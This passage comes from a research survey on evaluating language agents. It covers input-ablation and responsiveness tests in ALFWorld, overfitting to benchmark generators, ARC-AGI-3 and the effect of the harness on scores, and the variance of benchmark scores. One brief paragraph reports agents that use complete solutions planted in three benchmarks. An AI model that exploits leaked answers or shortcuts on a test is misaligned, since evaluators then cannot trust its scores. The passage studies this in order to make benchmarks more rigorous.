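| PPO-1.5B | 50.7 | 25.4 | 42.5 | 9.7 | 41.8 | 34.3 |

GiGPO-7B lost 17 points when its observations were emptied, 8 when decoys were added to the list, and 68 when both changes were made. The observations and the list contain much of the same information, so the agent can usually manage with either one. An experimenter who had made only one of the changes might have concluded that the agent hardly uses the source that was altered.

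The false hint lowered GiGPO-7B's score by 26.9 points. The agent went to the named receptacle first in every game, which is sensible because a person who gives a location is usually right. But checking the wrong place should use only one or two of the 50 steps allowed, and the agent could then search as usual. It often failed to recover, possibly because its prompt contains only the last two steps. The hint remains in the task text after the record of the fruitless visit has gone, so the agent may keep going back.

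Each agent played each game only once, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. For example, GiGPO-7B's drop of 4.5 points when actions failed amounts to six games. The larger drops also appeared in the seen rooms.

### How strongly an agent responds to a change

To find out which information an agent acts on at a particular step, Chen and Chen took 1,376 situations from the expert's successful games and edited them so that the right next action changed. They measured the agent's responsiveness as

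R = σ × [π(A | edited input) − π(A | original input)]

Here, π(A | input) is the probability that the agent chooses action A, estimated from eight samples. The sign σ is +1 if the edit should make A more likely and −1 if it should make A less likely. Suppose an agent takes a visible bowl with probability 0.9, and tries to take it with probability 0.2 after the edit removes the bowl from the input. Its responsiveness is −1 × (0.2 − 0.9) = 0.7. An agent that ignores the edit scores 0, and one that follows it perfectly scores 1.

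There were four kinds of edit:

- adding the target to a receptacle that doesn't hold it
- removing the target from a receptacle that does
- showing a closed receptacle as open and empty
- replacing the feedback on a successful action with "Nothing happens", ALFWorld's standard reply to a failed one

The researchers made each edit in the observation alone, in the action list alone and in both. The first three columns average over the four kinds of edit, and the last column covers only reported failures.

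| Agent | Observation | List | Both | Both, reported failures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO-7B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| GiGPO-1.5B | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| GRPO-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| PPO-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.03 |

GiGPO-7B responded more to the observation, while GiGPO-1.5B responded more to the list. GiGPO-7B hardly reacted to a report that its last action had failed, but it reacted almost perfectly to the other three kinds of edit, which changed where things were and what was open. Its average for those three was about 0.91 when both the observation and the list changed, if the four kinds of edit count equally.

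The measure also depends on how good the agent was before the edit. An agent that takes a visible bowl only half the time can't score above 0.5 when the bowl disappears, even if it always notices the disappearance. Comparing the columns for one agent is therefore safer than comparing agents.

Complete games with failing actions showed the same pattern. GiGPO-7B repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still solved most games because the failure became apparent later, when the next action it needed wasn't on the list, but this added 7.4 steps per game. Patrol has no such way to recover. A typical task requires handling an object three times, and the chance that all three attempts work is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. Patrol solved 33.6% of the games. With an added rule to repeat any action that gets the reply "Nothing happens", it again solved all of them, with fewer than two extra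 steps on average.

### What stays the same gets learned

ALFWorld changes the room and the positions of the objects, but bowls still tend to be in cabinets, the action list still reveals the target, and each type of task still requires the same steps in the same order. An agent that has learned these three regularities can complete tasks in a new room without learning much about the room. Relying on them almost never fails, so training does not encourage the agent to do more.

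Some of this is useful knowledge, since bowls are often in cabinets in real kitchens too, and Shridhar and colleagues wanted agents to use such expectations. The action list is harder to defend, because a household robot wouldn't receive a list that reveals what it is looking for.

Agents can ignore even the task text if the rest of the input makes the next step predictable. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, took situations from recorded episodes, replaced the task with "xxxx" and told the models they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of its ALFWorld responses. It acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested a next step, such as after the agent had just carried an object to a shelf, but only 28.9% of the time when the next step was still open.

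The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on recorded episodes and gave them new tasks for which the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, the models repeated the recorded action more often as training progressed. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. This is probably because a model can predict most recorded actions from the situation alone, so imitation doesn't teach it to check the task.

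The proposed remedy adds a penalty during training. For each recorded response, the program calculates how much harder the response is to predict under a wrong task than under the right one. The penalty applies if this ratio falls below its value before training. With Qwen3-8B, the average success rate in unfamiliar settings rose from 42.5% to 47.6%.

Engländer and colleagues, who planted complete solutions in three benchmarks, found a similar effect of narrow training. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on AppWorld's own training tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. The copy trained on AppWorld solved more AppWorld tasks at the first attempt (44.2% against 34.5%), but used the planted solutions less often (3.7% against 6.3% of runs). It also solved slightly fewer tasks when given ten attempts.

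### An audit for shortcuts

A benchmark designer can look for such shortcuts in four steps:

1. Write a scripted reference. The simplest script does nothing, and even that can do well. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that it passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because those tasks are deliberately impossible and count as solved if nothing changes. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The designer can then add training-set frequencies and one observed fact at a time until the script matches the best agents. A high score is evidence only that an agent can do what the script does.
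2. Blank the inputs, first separately and then together. Blanking them during the test shows what a trained agent relies on, while training a new agent without them helps to show what the benchmark requires.
3. Add decoys to inputs that the agent can't do without, such as a list that also supplies the names of commands. A script that ignores the decoys can confirm that the task is still solvable.
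4. Make some actions fail, and record whether the agent tries again. A script that checks its results, like the version of Patrol that repeats failed actions, shows what score is possible.

The second step needs care. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) showed why in *Shifting the Baseline*, using agents that follow directions through photographed houses. When training kept the agents on the correct route, those without vision reached the destination in 22.1% of unseen cases, compared with 19.6% for agents with all inputs. When training let the agents choose their own moves, those with all inputs did better, reaching it in 21.8% of cases compared with 13.9%. An agent with an input removed can therefore score higher because the full agent was trained poorly, and not only because the task has a shortcut.

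Auditing an agent with the full set of LOOKOUT tests takes 15 to 40 minutes on one H200 graphics processor.

Chen and Chen point out that agents may also fail a test because it is unfamiliar, since decoys and randomly failing actions never occurred in training. They propose fine-tuning a control agent on games with such disturbances. If it then copes in unseen rooms, the original agent probably lacked experience rather than the ability to perceive what had happened. If it still fails, unfamiliarity alone does not explain the failure.

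In the map-service experiments of Lv and colleagues, training with unexpected messages almost removed the agent's losses when a tool redirected it, which suggests that experience matters a great deal. But a control agent could also learn a new routine, such as repeating an action whenever it reads "Nothing happens". To rule this out, the designer should save some kinds of disturbance for the final test, or at least reword the failure message there.

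The agents in LOOKOUT are also small and based on models from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform. Patrol's result doesn't have this limitation, because it concerns the benchmark itself.

### Asking agents what they know

Another way to separate finishing a task from knowing the environment is to question the agent afterwards. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) do this with Task2Quiz in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* They generated 30 text-game environments with up to 20 rooms, and 224 tasks that take the agent past as many rooms and objects as possible. A program then turned the facts of each environment into questions. The 1,967 questions cover where things are, which rooms connect and in which direction, which key fits which lock, and whether something is open or locked.

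The agent can't know the contents of a room it never entered. The program therefore checks the record of the agent's actions, and if the agent had no chance to learn a fact, the correct answer to a question about it becomes "non-answerable". The table gives the percentages of tasks solved and questions answered correctly by agents that kept their full history.

| Model | Tasks | All questions | Location | Connections |
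|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8 | 50.2 | 62.5 | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8 | 54.3 | 68.4 | 59.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2 | 52.4 | 62.9 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 69.9 |

Qwen3-32B solved the fewest tasks but scored highest on the quiz. The researchers conclude that task success is a poor guide to how well an agent understands its environment. However, an agent that explores little faces more questions whose correct answer is "non-answerable", and it can earn credit by giving that answer. The researchers found that models often earned credit this way on questions about connections and directions. Qwen3-32B had a large lead on connections but none on location, so its high total may partly reflect how little it explored.

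A fairer comparison would score the answerable questions separately and report how many there were. An experimenter could also show every agent the same recorded episode before the quiz, which would test memory and understanding separately from exploration. The experimenter could measure exploration by counting the facts each agent had the chance to learn.

The results for GLM-4.6 are better evidence that the two abilities differ. It solved every task in the smallest environments and far fewer in the largest, but its quiz score stayed fairly stable. Still, an agent may have good reason not to learn facts its task doesn't require, so a low quiz score isn't necessarily a fault.

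A correct answer also doesn't show that the agent will act on what it knows. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compared agents' beliefs about simple grid worlds with the actions they chose. It concluded that some failures came from how the agents turned information into action, not from missing information. An agent like GiGPO-7B might correctly answer that its last action had failed and still not retry it, so a quiz can't replace the test in which actions fail.

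## When agents learn the generator instead of the task

Patrol, the ALFWorld script, succeeds in new rooms because it relies on how the benchmark distributes its objects. Agents can learn such regularities from any benchmark that draws its episodes from a generator, and testing them on new episodes won't reveal that they have, because every episode shares the same regularities.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the benchmark is supposed to represent. In the five-action bandit, the learner stops exploring at its first reward, which is always 1. A more cautious learner tries all five actions before settling on the best. Suppose the developer wants an agent for a wider range of bandits, including some in which a second action gives a reward of 0.5. The table shows the expected reward per try over twenty tries.

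| Agent | One rewarding action | A second action gives 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first reward | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Tries all five actions first | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The hasty learner assumes that no action can be better than the first one that gives a reward. This is true in every environment the generator produces, so the hasty learner is the better agent on the benchmark, but it is the worse one wherever the assumption is false. Testing it with a million new seeds would not reveal this weakness, because the same generator would produce those environments too.

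### Fitting and overfitting

Whiteson and colleagues describe an evaluation as an interaction between a designer, who builds an agent, and an evaluator, who tests it. They assume the designer wants the highest score, even from an agent that is useless elsewhere. They don't think researchers are dishonest, but if a test can withstand such a designer, honest researchers don't have to worry about their unintentional bias.

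A test usually stands for a target distribution, the range of conditions in which the agent is meant to work. Fitting an agent to the target distribution is always desirable. Overfitting means customising it to the test at the expense of the target. If the target were bandits with a single rewarding action, the hasty learner would be well designed.

The researchers distinguish three kinds of overfitting:

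- In data overfitting, what the agent has learned fits one sample of data and fails on another sample from the same environment.
- In environment overfitting, the learning algorithm itself fits one environment. Its designer may have chosen the learning rate or the starting values by trial and error in the simulator, which supplies unlimited data.
- In uncertainty overfitting, the agent fits the test's distribution of environments, which only approximates the target distribution.

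They also ran an experiment to show that testing in many environments can reveal an ability that testing in only one would miss. It used tile coding, a method that divides the range of each measurement into tiles and learns a value for every tile. One version was given the exact range for each environment, another used a fixed range wide enough for all of them, and a third widened its range whenever a measurement fell outside it. The environments were variations on three classic control problems, with distorted measurements. The researchers tuned each version on 25 environments, choosing from 3,024 settings, and then tested it on 100 new ones.

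On all three problems, the adaptive version beat the one with the fixed range and did about as well as the one given the exact range. In a single environment, the designer could have looked up the range, so adapting would have brought no advantage. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the environments to favour the adaptive version, so the experiment shows what a test can detect but isn't evidence about which method is better in general.

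### Open, secret and meta-generalised tests

In the open method, the generator is public, so designers can draw as many environments from it as they like. The evaluator tests each agent on newly drawn ones. This protects against environment overfitting, because nobody knows which environments the test will contain. It doesn't protect against uncertainty overfitting, so the hasty learner would win. The method's advantage is that research groups can compare agents tested years apart.

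Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues accepted this limitation in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (2009). They reasoned that researchers inevitably learn more about a benchmark's distribution as they use it, and that nobody can control what researchers know. If agents approach the highest possible score, the evaluator can enlarge the set of environments.

The secret method, which they proposed two years later, hides the generator. Designers receive a fixed set of sample environments and must build an agent that would do well under any generator that could plausibly have produced them. This also protects against uncertainty overfitting. The evaluator doesn't have to define a distribution, as long as someone can produce suitable environments. But a neutral third party has to run the test and guard the secret, so Whiteson and colleagues consider the method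 practical mainly for competitions, where everyone takes the test at about the same time.

The meta-generalised method doesn't need a secret generator, because it draws the generator itself at random. Suppose that one corner of the nine-room maze holds the exit in 70% of episodes, and each of the other three holds it in 10%. The feedback shows only whether the agent has reached the exit. The test consists of several series of mazes, and each series has a new most likely corner. An agent can learn which corner that is during the series, but its designer can't build the answer in beforehand.

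Mixing the series together would destroy this structure, because the exit is in each corner 25% of the time over the whole test. The method's drawback is that it needs many episodes, since a result for one favourite corner takes a whole series of mazes and the evaluator needs many series. Designers can also still fit their agents to the distribution from which the evaluator draws the generators.

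### Levels that the generator can't produce

A generator can produce an enormous number of levels and still leave out the ones that matter. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, wrote generators for four simple arcade games. Each could produce about 10⁸ levels at low difficulty and 10²⁴ at high difficulty. The agents, small networks trained from scratch, got a new level in every episode, so they had almost no chance to memorise one.

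In some runs the difficulty was fixed. In others, on a scale from 0 to 1, it rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. The researchers then tested the agents on difficult generated levels and on five human-designed levels per game. The table gives average scores, as a percentage of the highest possible score, for the training method that did best on the difficult generated levels.

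| Game | Generated levels | Levels designed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63 | 64 |
| Zelda | 66 | 29 |
| Boulderdash | 28 | 14 |
| Frogs | 57 | 0 |

In Frogs, the player has to cross roads and rivers to reach a goal at the top of the screen. The agents won 57% of the difficult generated levels and none of the levels designed by people. In Solarfox, they did equally well on both. The researchers conclude that generalising to levels designed by people depends heavily on the generator's design.

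To find out what was missing, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels of each game and grouped them by similarity. One human-designed Frogs level has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. The human-designed Boulderdash levels were unlike anything from the generator, which makes more varied, cave-like maps. But this method doesn't explain every failure. Four of the five human-designed Frogs levels were close to a group of generated ones, and the researchers aren't sure why the agents failed on those. In Zelda, all the levels fell into a single group, yet the agents scored less than half as much on the human-designed ones.

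### Why a seed is a poor description of a level

The failure in Frogs was hard to diagnose because an experimenter can't tell from a seed what kind of level it will produce. This is Kirk and colleagues' main objection to purely procedural benchmarks, in which a program generates everything from the seed. In such a benchmark, an experimenter can vary only the number of training seeds, as in the CoinRun and Procgen experiments. Testing whether an agent copes with, say, rivers in the starting row would require labelling the levels one by one or taking the generator apart.

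A generator with named parameters allows more precise tests. In an example from the survey, an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. There are then three kinds of test:

- Interpolation uses values from the training range, such as friction 0.5 with gravity 1.
- Combinatorial interpolation uses familiar values in a new combination, such as 0.5 for both.
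- Extrapolation uses values outside the range, such as friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5.

An experimenter can't easily tell from seeds alone which of these a new level requires. A test on new Procgen seeds might contain new combinations, but the experimenter wouldn't know how many.

Kirk and colleagues recommend a mixture of generated and controllable parts. Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, generates the floor plans but lets the researcher set the visual style. MiniHack, a toolkit for dungeon games, lets the researcher describe part of a level in detail and have the program fill in the rest. But named parameters also make it easier for a developer to generate exactly the training levels needed for a known test.

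### When a private test set is too similar to the public one

Keeping the test instances private doesn't solve this problem if they come from the same distribution as the public ones. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) argues that the problem has already weakened its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. The Foundation made every puzzle different and kept the test puzzles private, so nobody could look up the answers.

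A developer can get round this by covering the whole space of puzzles during training. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, a private test puzzle will probably resemble something from training, even if the exact puzzle is new, so the model has little left to work out during the test. The aim in CoinRun was a small gap in performance between familiar and new levels, but here a small gap means that the private set no longer tests how an agent handles something unfamiliar.

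The Foundation believes this has happened with leading models, whether or not their developers intended it. As evidence, it cites a passage from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning that refers to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the benchmark's codes for the two colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark.

The passage is good evidence that the model had encountered ARC puzzles in training, but weak evidence that it had trained on millions of imitations. The puzzle format has been public since 2019, so a model could know the colour codes from ordinary web pages. The argument doesn't depend on this case, though, and applies to any benchmark whose format others can imitate and whose solutions a program can check, including most of the grid worlds and mazes discussed so far.

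### Hand-built games as an alternative

The Foundation responded by no longer trying to make the public and private sets similar. ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026 and has 135 turn-based puzzle games, of which 25 are public, 55 are semi-private for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas the public games in ARC-AGI-3 are only a demonstration.

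People designed the games individually, so there is no generator to learn. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has at most seven kinds of action, and has to find out both the rules and the goal. The designers tested whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. They also required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

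Ten people tried each game to check that its difficulty was reasonable, and at least two had to complete it without instructions. This testing was far more expensive than drawing another seed. It involved 486 people and 414 candidate games, at $115 to $140 per person for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game solved.

The Foundation published a script that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves recorded from human players. It works like the maze script, but on a larger scale, and was meant to show how little a public score can mean. The official leaderboard therefore never includes results on the public set.

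The Foundation also objects to harnesses built for the benchmark. It hired researchers to develop general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, including games the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, TR87, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another, BP35, the model scored 0% with and without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on games the developers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones.

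The example doesn't quite support this, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three development games. The harness worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on the other, so its benefit carried over unevenly. The result does show that the model could read the grid and play through the normal interface, so its 0% score on TR87 wasn't due to an inability to do either.

### From below 1% to 100%

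In March 2026, the best model on the semi-private games was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.5%. The score measures efficiency and not just success. If a human baseline player needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the level score is

min(1.15, h / a)²

The baseline is the performance of a fairly efficient first-time player. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score 0. An agent that finished every level but took 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%.

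By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

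OpenAI stands to benefit from this explanation, and it used the games that the Foundation does not accept for official scores. But both runs used the same model on the same games, so any prior knowledge of the games would have helped in both. François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks, largely accepted the point. The Decoder quotes him as saying that general settings are fair if they are available to every customer and nobody developed them for this benchmark. He saw a possible parity problem between providers but found it acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

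ARC Prize has since tested models on the semi-private games under both conditions. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. With a provider adapter, the model also keeps its reasoning, and the software condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post from September, gives these results for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
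|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The score depended heavily on how much the model reasoned before each move when it used the standard harness, but hardly at all when it used the adapter. The adapter also cost less at every level of effort in the table, with runs costing $17,000 to $19,000 compared with $26,000 to $48,000. A harness that discards an agent's reasoning removes some of what the agent has learned during the episode, so a capable learner can appear to learn poorly.

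ARC Prize announced its 2026 results on December 4. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score, 81.2%. Alexis Fox, who helped develop the Duke harness, and co-authors won first place for research papers. Their approach gives the model a complete record of the game and lets it search that record with code. The Foundation had used this idea as an example of benchmark-specific engineering, but it turned out to be useful more widely.

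The test settings can't explain the whole rise, since scores with the standard harness also went from 0.5% to 81.2% in about nine months. Some of the rise must come from better models, and some could come from training on large numbers of imitation games, which the Foundation calls domain-specific overfitting. ARC Prize states that the hidden set prevents agents from memorising the games. It does prevent them from memorising individual solutions, but we can't tell from hidden-set scores whether a developer has trained a model on similar games.

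The competition, which uses the fully private games, raises the same question. The programs run without internet access on limited hardware, and the winner scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The entry's agents test guesses about a game's rules with short series of actions and write confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. They are not trained on the test games, so anything they learn about a particular game is in those files or in the conversation. However, one selected entry also used a model previously trained with reinforcement learning on records of agents running in the same software. It is unclear how much of the agents' performance comes from that training and how much from their notes.

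One way to find out would be to test the same models on a clearly different kind of game. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. In 2009, Whiteson and colleagues similarly recommended enlarging benchmarks that agents have nearly mastered.

### What each remedy costs

A benchmark designer who doesn't have the resources to build 135 games by hand can keep agents from overfitting to the test in several ways that take less work. These methods differ in how much of the test other researchers can inspect and repeat.

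| Remedy | What others can inspect beforehand | When others can repeat the test exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Secret seeds | The generator and all wordings | After the evaluator releases the seeds |
| Values drawn at test time | The generator and all wordings | Afterwards, if the evaluator records the seeds |
| Secret templates | Everything except the test wordings | After the evaluator releases the templates |
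| Secret generator | Sample instances only | After the evaluator releases the generator |
| Shifted parameter ranges | Everything, if the new range is public | At any time, if the new range is public |

Keeping the seeds secret stops developers from storing answers to the test instances, and every agent can still face the same instances. It does not prevent agents from learning habits that suit the generator, such as stopping at the first reward. Secrecy reduces openness only slightly and temporarily, because the evaluator can release the seeds with the results and choose new ones for the next round. To prove that the seeds stayed the same, the evaluator can publish in advance a hash of the seeds combined with a long random string. Without the string, a developer could find the seeds by hashing every likely number.

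If the program draws the values only when the test begins, no list of them can leak. The open method of Whiteson and colleagues works this way and has the same weakness as secret seeds. Drawing the values at test time also makes comparisons noisier, because two agents face different instances unless they take the test together. Nobody can inspect the instances in advance, so an automatic check has to reject impossible ones.

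Keeping the templates secret prevents developers from seeing every phrasing, as they soon do with a small public pool like LLF-Bench's. But readers then have to trust that the hidden texts describe the same task, and a few of the rewordings in ALFWorld-Para didn't. Independent reviewers could check the texts before the test. The texts also become less secret with use, because testing a commercial model means sending them to the company's servers. For this reason, the Foundation calls its 55 games for such models semi-private.

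A secret generator gives the best protection of the five but has the biggest drawbacks. Other researchers can't calculate the best fixed policy or check the generator for faults. The missing third key in Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid worlds, for instance, would be very hard to notice from scores alone. A group that wants to test a new agent later has to ask the evaluator, who may have stopped running the test. ARC Prize partly makes up for this by requiring prizewinners to publish their programs, which lets others inspect the agents, though not the games.

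An evaluator can make the whole benchmark public and test agents on parameter values outside the training range. For example, developers might train agents on mazes with nine rooms, and the evaluator might test them on mazes with 25. The evaluator then has to trust developers not to train on larger mazes, which anyone can generate. Keeping only the test range secret removes the need for that trust and still lets researchers examine the code.

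A low score outside the training range is harder to interpret. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a policy to handle entirely unseen values correctly unless it has prior knowledge or can adapt during the test. A benchmark for learning agents is meant to measure adaptation, so the designer should confirm that an agent can discover the new value from its observations and feedback. If a simple scripted learner succeeds in the larger mazes without knowing the range, an agent's failure there can't be explained by a lack of available information.

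## Scoring a benchmark whose episodes differ

Randomising a benchmark makes its scores noisier. If one agent escapes 70% of its mazes and another escapes 60%, the first may be better, or it may have been given easier mazes and more familiar wordings. An agent's language model usually also samples its replies at random, so the agent can succeed once and then fail in the same maze with the same wording. An evaluator can reduce this noise without running more episodes by choosing carefully which episodes to run.

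### Three sources of variation

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on n instances, words the task in m ways, and runs every combination r times. This is a crossed design, because every instance appears with every wording. If each wording makes all instances harder or easier by the same amount, the variance of the agent's average score is

σ²(instance)/n + σ²(wording)/m + σ²(run)/(nmr)

The three standard deviations measure how much results vary between instances, between wordings, and between repeated runs of the same instance and wording. The square root of the total is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the agent's true average over everything the generator could draw.

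Take standard deviations of 0.30 for instances, 0.10 for wordings and 0.35 for runs, which would fit an agent that succeeds about two thirds of the time. With 20 mazes, 5 wordings and one run of each combination, the variance is

0.09/20 + 0.01/5 + 0.1225/100 = 0.0077

The standard error is 0.088, so a 95% interval extends about 17 percentage points on either side of the score. If each of the 100 runs instead draws its own maze and wording, all three variances are divided by 100, and the standard error falls to 0.047.

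| How the evaluator uses 100 runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 maze, 1 wording, 100 repeats | 0.318 |
| 10 mazes × 5 wordings × 2 repeats | 0.111 |
| 20 mazes × 5 wordings | 0.088 |
| 100 mazes, each with its own wording | 0.047 |

For the design in the first row, the standard error calculated from the repeats alone applies only to one maze in one wording. It is 0.035, which would make this design look the most precise. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes the same point about language models that grade texts, where agreement between repeated runs supports conclusions only about the one prompt and model used.

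Adding mazes can only partly make up for a lack of wordings. With five wordings, the crossed design would need 509 mazes and 2,545 runs to match the precision of 100 independent draws. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar limit on agent leaderboards that used few harnesses. They scored the reliability of the leaderboards' model rankings from 0 to 1. Where the small number of harnesses caused most of the uncertainty, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised this score by at most 0.097.

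The relative size of the three variances depends on the benchmark. In *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark of network configuration tasks, differences between randomised instances of the same template accounted for a median of 56.7% of the variance in scores. For the multiple-choice exam MMLU, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributed about 80% of the uncertainty in the average score to the choice of questions and 2.7% to the prompt.

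A single faulty wording can distort an estimate of how much wording matters. One of Messing's five prompts didn't ask for a letter as the answer, so many responses were cut off before they reached one. Messing excluded this prompt, but counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to prompt wording to 70%. An evaluator should therefore check that the wordings are equivalent before making the estimate.

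*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes about 1% of the variance in its scores to repeats. But about a quarter of the variance is unexplained, and some of that could come from randomness in individual replies, so the 1% figure is weak evidence that repeated runs of the same task would agree.

The formula also leaves out interactions, such as a wording that confuses the agent only in mazes with many doors. An interaction between instance and wording adds its own variance divided by nm, and repeating the same combinations does not reduce this term. Messing gives a fuller formula that includes such terms, and recommends running a small crossed pilot to estimate each variance, then calculating the standard error of possible designs.

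### What the crossed design offers in return

If every run has its own maze and wording, the evaluator can't tell which of the two caused a particular failure. The crossed design runs every maze with every wording, so the evaluator can separate their effects. An agent that fails in maze 7 with all five wordings probably has trouble with the maze, while one that fails with the third wording in most mazes probably has trouble with the wording.

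Using the same mazes also makes the comparison between two wordings more precise, because differences in maze difficulty cancel out. With 20 mazes, the standard error of the difference is 11 percentage points, compared with 15 if each wording had its own 20 mazes. Even so, only a difference of more than about 22 points would be clear. An evaluator who wants both a precise score and a diagnosis could use independent draws for the score and a separate crossed set to find the cause of any loss.

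### Comparing agents on the same seeds

The same cancellation helps when the evaluator compares two agents. Both agents get the same seeds, and the evaluator averages the differences between their scores. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the gain for n seeds:

variance with pairing = variance without pairing − (2/n) × covariance of the two scores

If both agents' scores vary equally and have a correlation of ρ, each paired run gives as much precision as 1/(1 − ρ) independent ones. If each maze and wording raises or lowers both agents' scores by the same amount, the earlier standard deviations give a correlation of 0.45, so 100 paired runs are equivalent to 182 independent ones. The standard error of the difference falls from 0.067 to 0.049.

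The crossed design with 20 mazes and 5 wordings gains even more, because pairing lowers its standard error from 0.124 to the same 0.049. The design can therefore be a good way to compare two agents, even though it is a poor way to measure one agent's score. Pairing helps only to the extent that both agents find the same mazes and wordings hard. Hardy and colleagues point out that the effects of conditions cancel when they are equal for all models, but an advantage that one model has under particular conditions does not cancel.

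Sharma tested pairing in a simulated economy, comparing tax policies that a program learned with and without a basic income. One measure of wealth inequality fell by 0.039, with a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 from 22 paired seeds. An analysis that ignored the pairing gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Correlations between the paired results were mostly above 0.9. Language-model agents will probably benefit less, because the seeds in this simulator also fixed the randomness in learning. If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the comparison noisier.

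The seed usually fixes the environment but not the replies of a model that runs on a company's servers. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of agent memory, therefore draws conclusions only from comparisons across seeds. Its software also records a fingerprint of the set-up at the start of each run, and the researchers compare only runs with matching fingerprints.

Two agents can also get different draws from the same seed. If the maze benchmark uses one random sequence both to choose a feedback phrase at every step and to generate the next maze, an agent that takes more steps will get a different next maze. *CostBench* (2025), a test of planning with tools that have costs, calculates a separate seed for each query and each tool from one global seed, so a draw doesn't depend on how many came before it.

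### A paired study of paraphrases

In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (October 2026), Li, Tan and colleagues give a good example of how to carry out and report such a comparison. They tested a robot model called OpenVLA, which its developers had fine-tuned on one instruction for each of ten tasks. The benchmark normally tests the model on the same ten instructions. In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to move a bowl to a plate.

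Every condition used the same 250 initial states in the same order, and the software logged a hash of each state so that the researchers could check the pairing. They analysed the results in three ways:

- For each success rate, they calculated a Wilson interval, which remains sensible near 0% and 100%. One model succeeded in all 250 episodes of another set of tasks, and its interval was 98.5% to 100%. The simplest textbook formula would have given an interval of zero width.
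- For each difference, they used a bootstrap over pairs. A program drew 250 pairs at random, allowing repeats, and calculated the difference in success. It did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results formed the interval.
- They also used McNemar's test, which looks only at pairs where one condition succeeded and the other failed, and asks whether chance could explain how they split.

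Paraphrasing lowered success from 85.6% to 47.6%, a loss of 38.0 points, with an interval of 31.2 to 44.8 if the ten tasks are treated as fixed. Resampling tasks as well as episodes widened the interval to between 21.6 and 53.2 points, because the effect varied greatly between tasks. Success rose from 84% to 92% on one task and fell from 100% to 32% on another.

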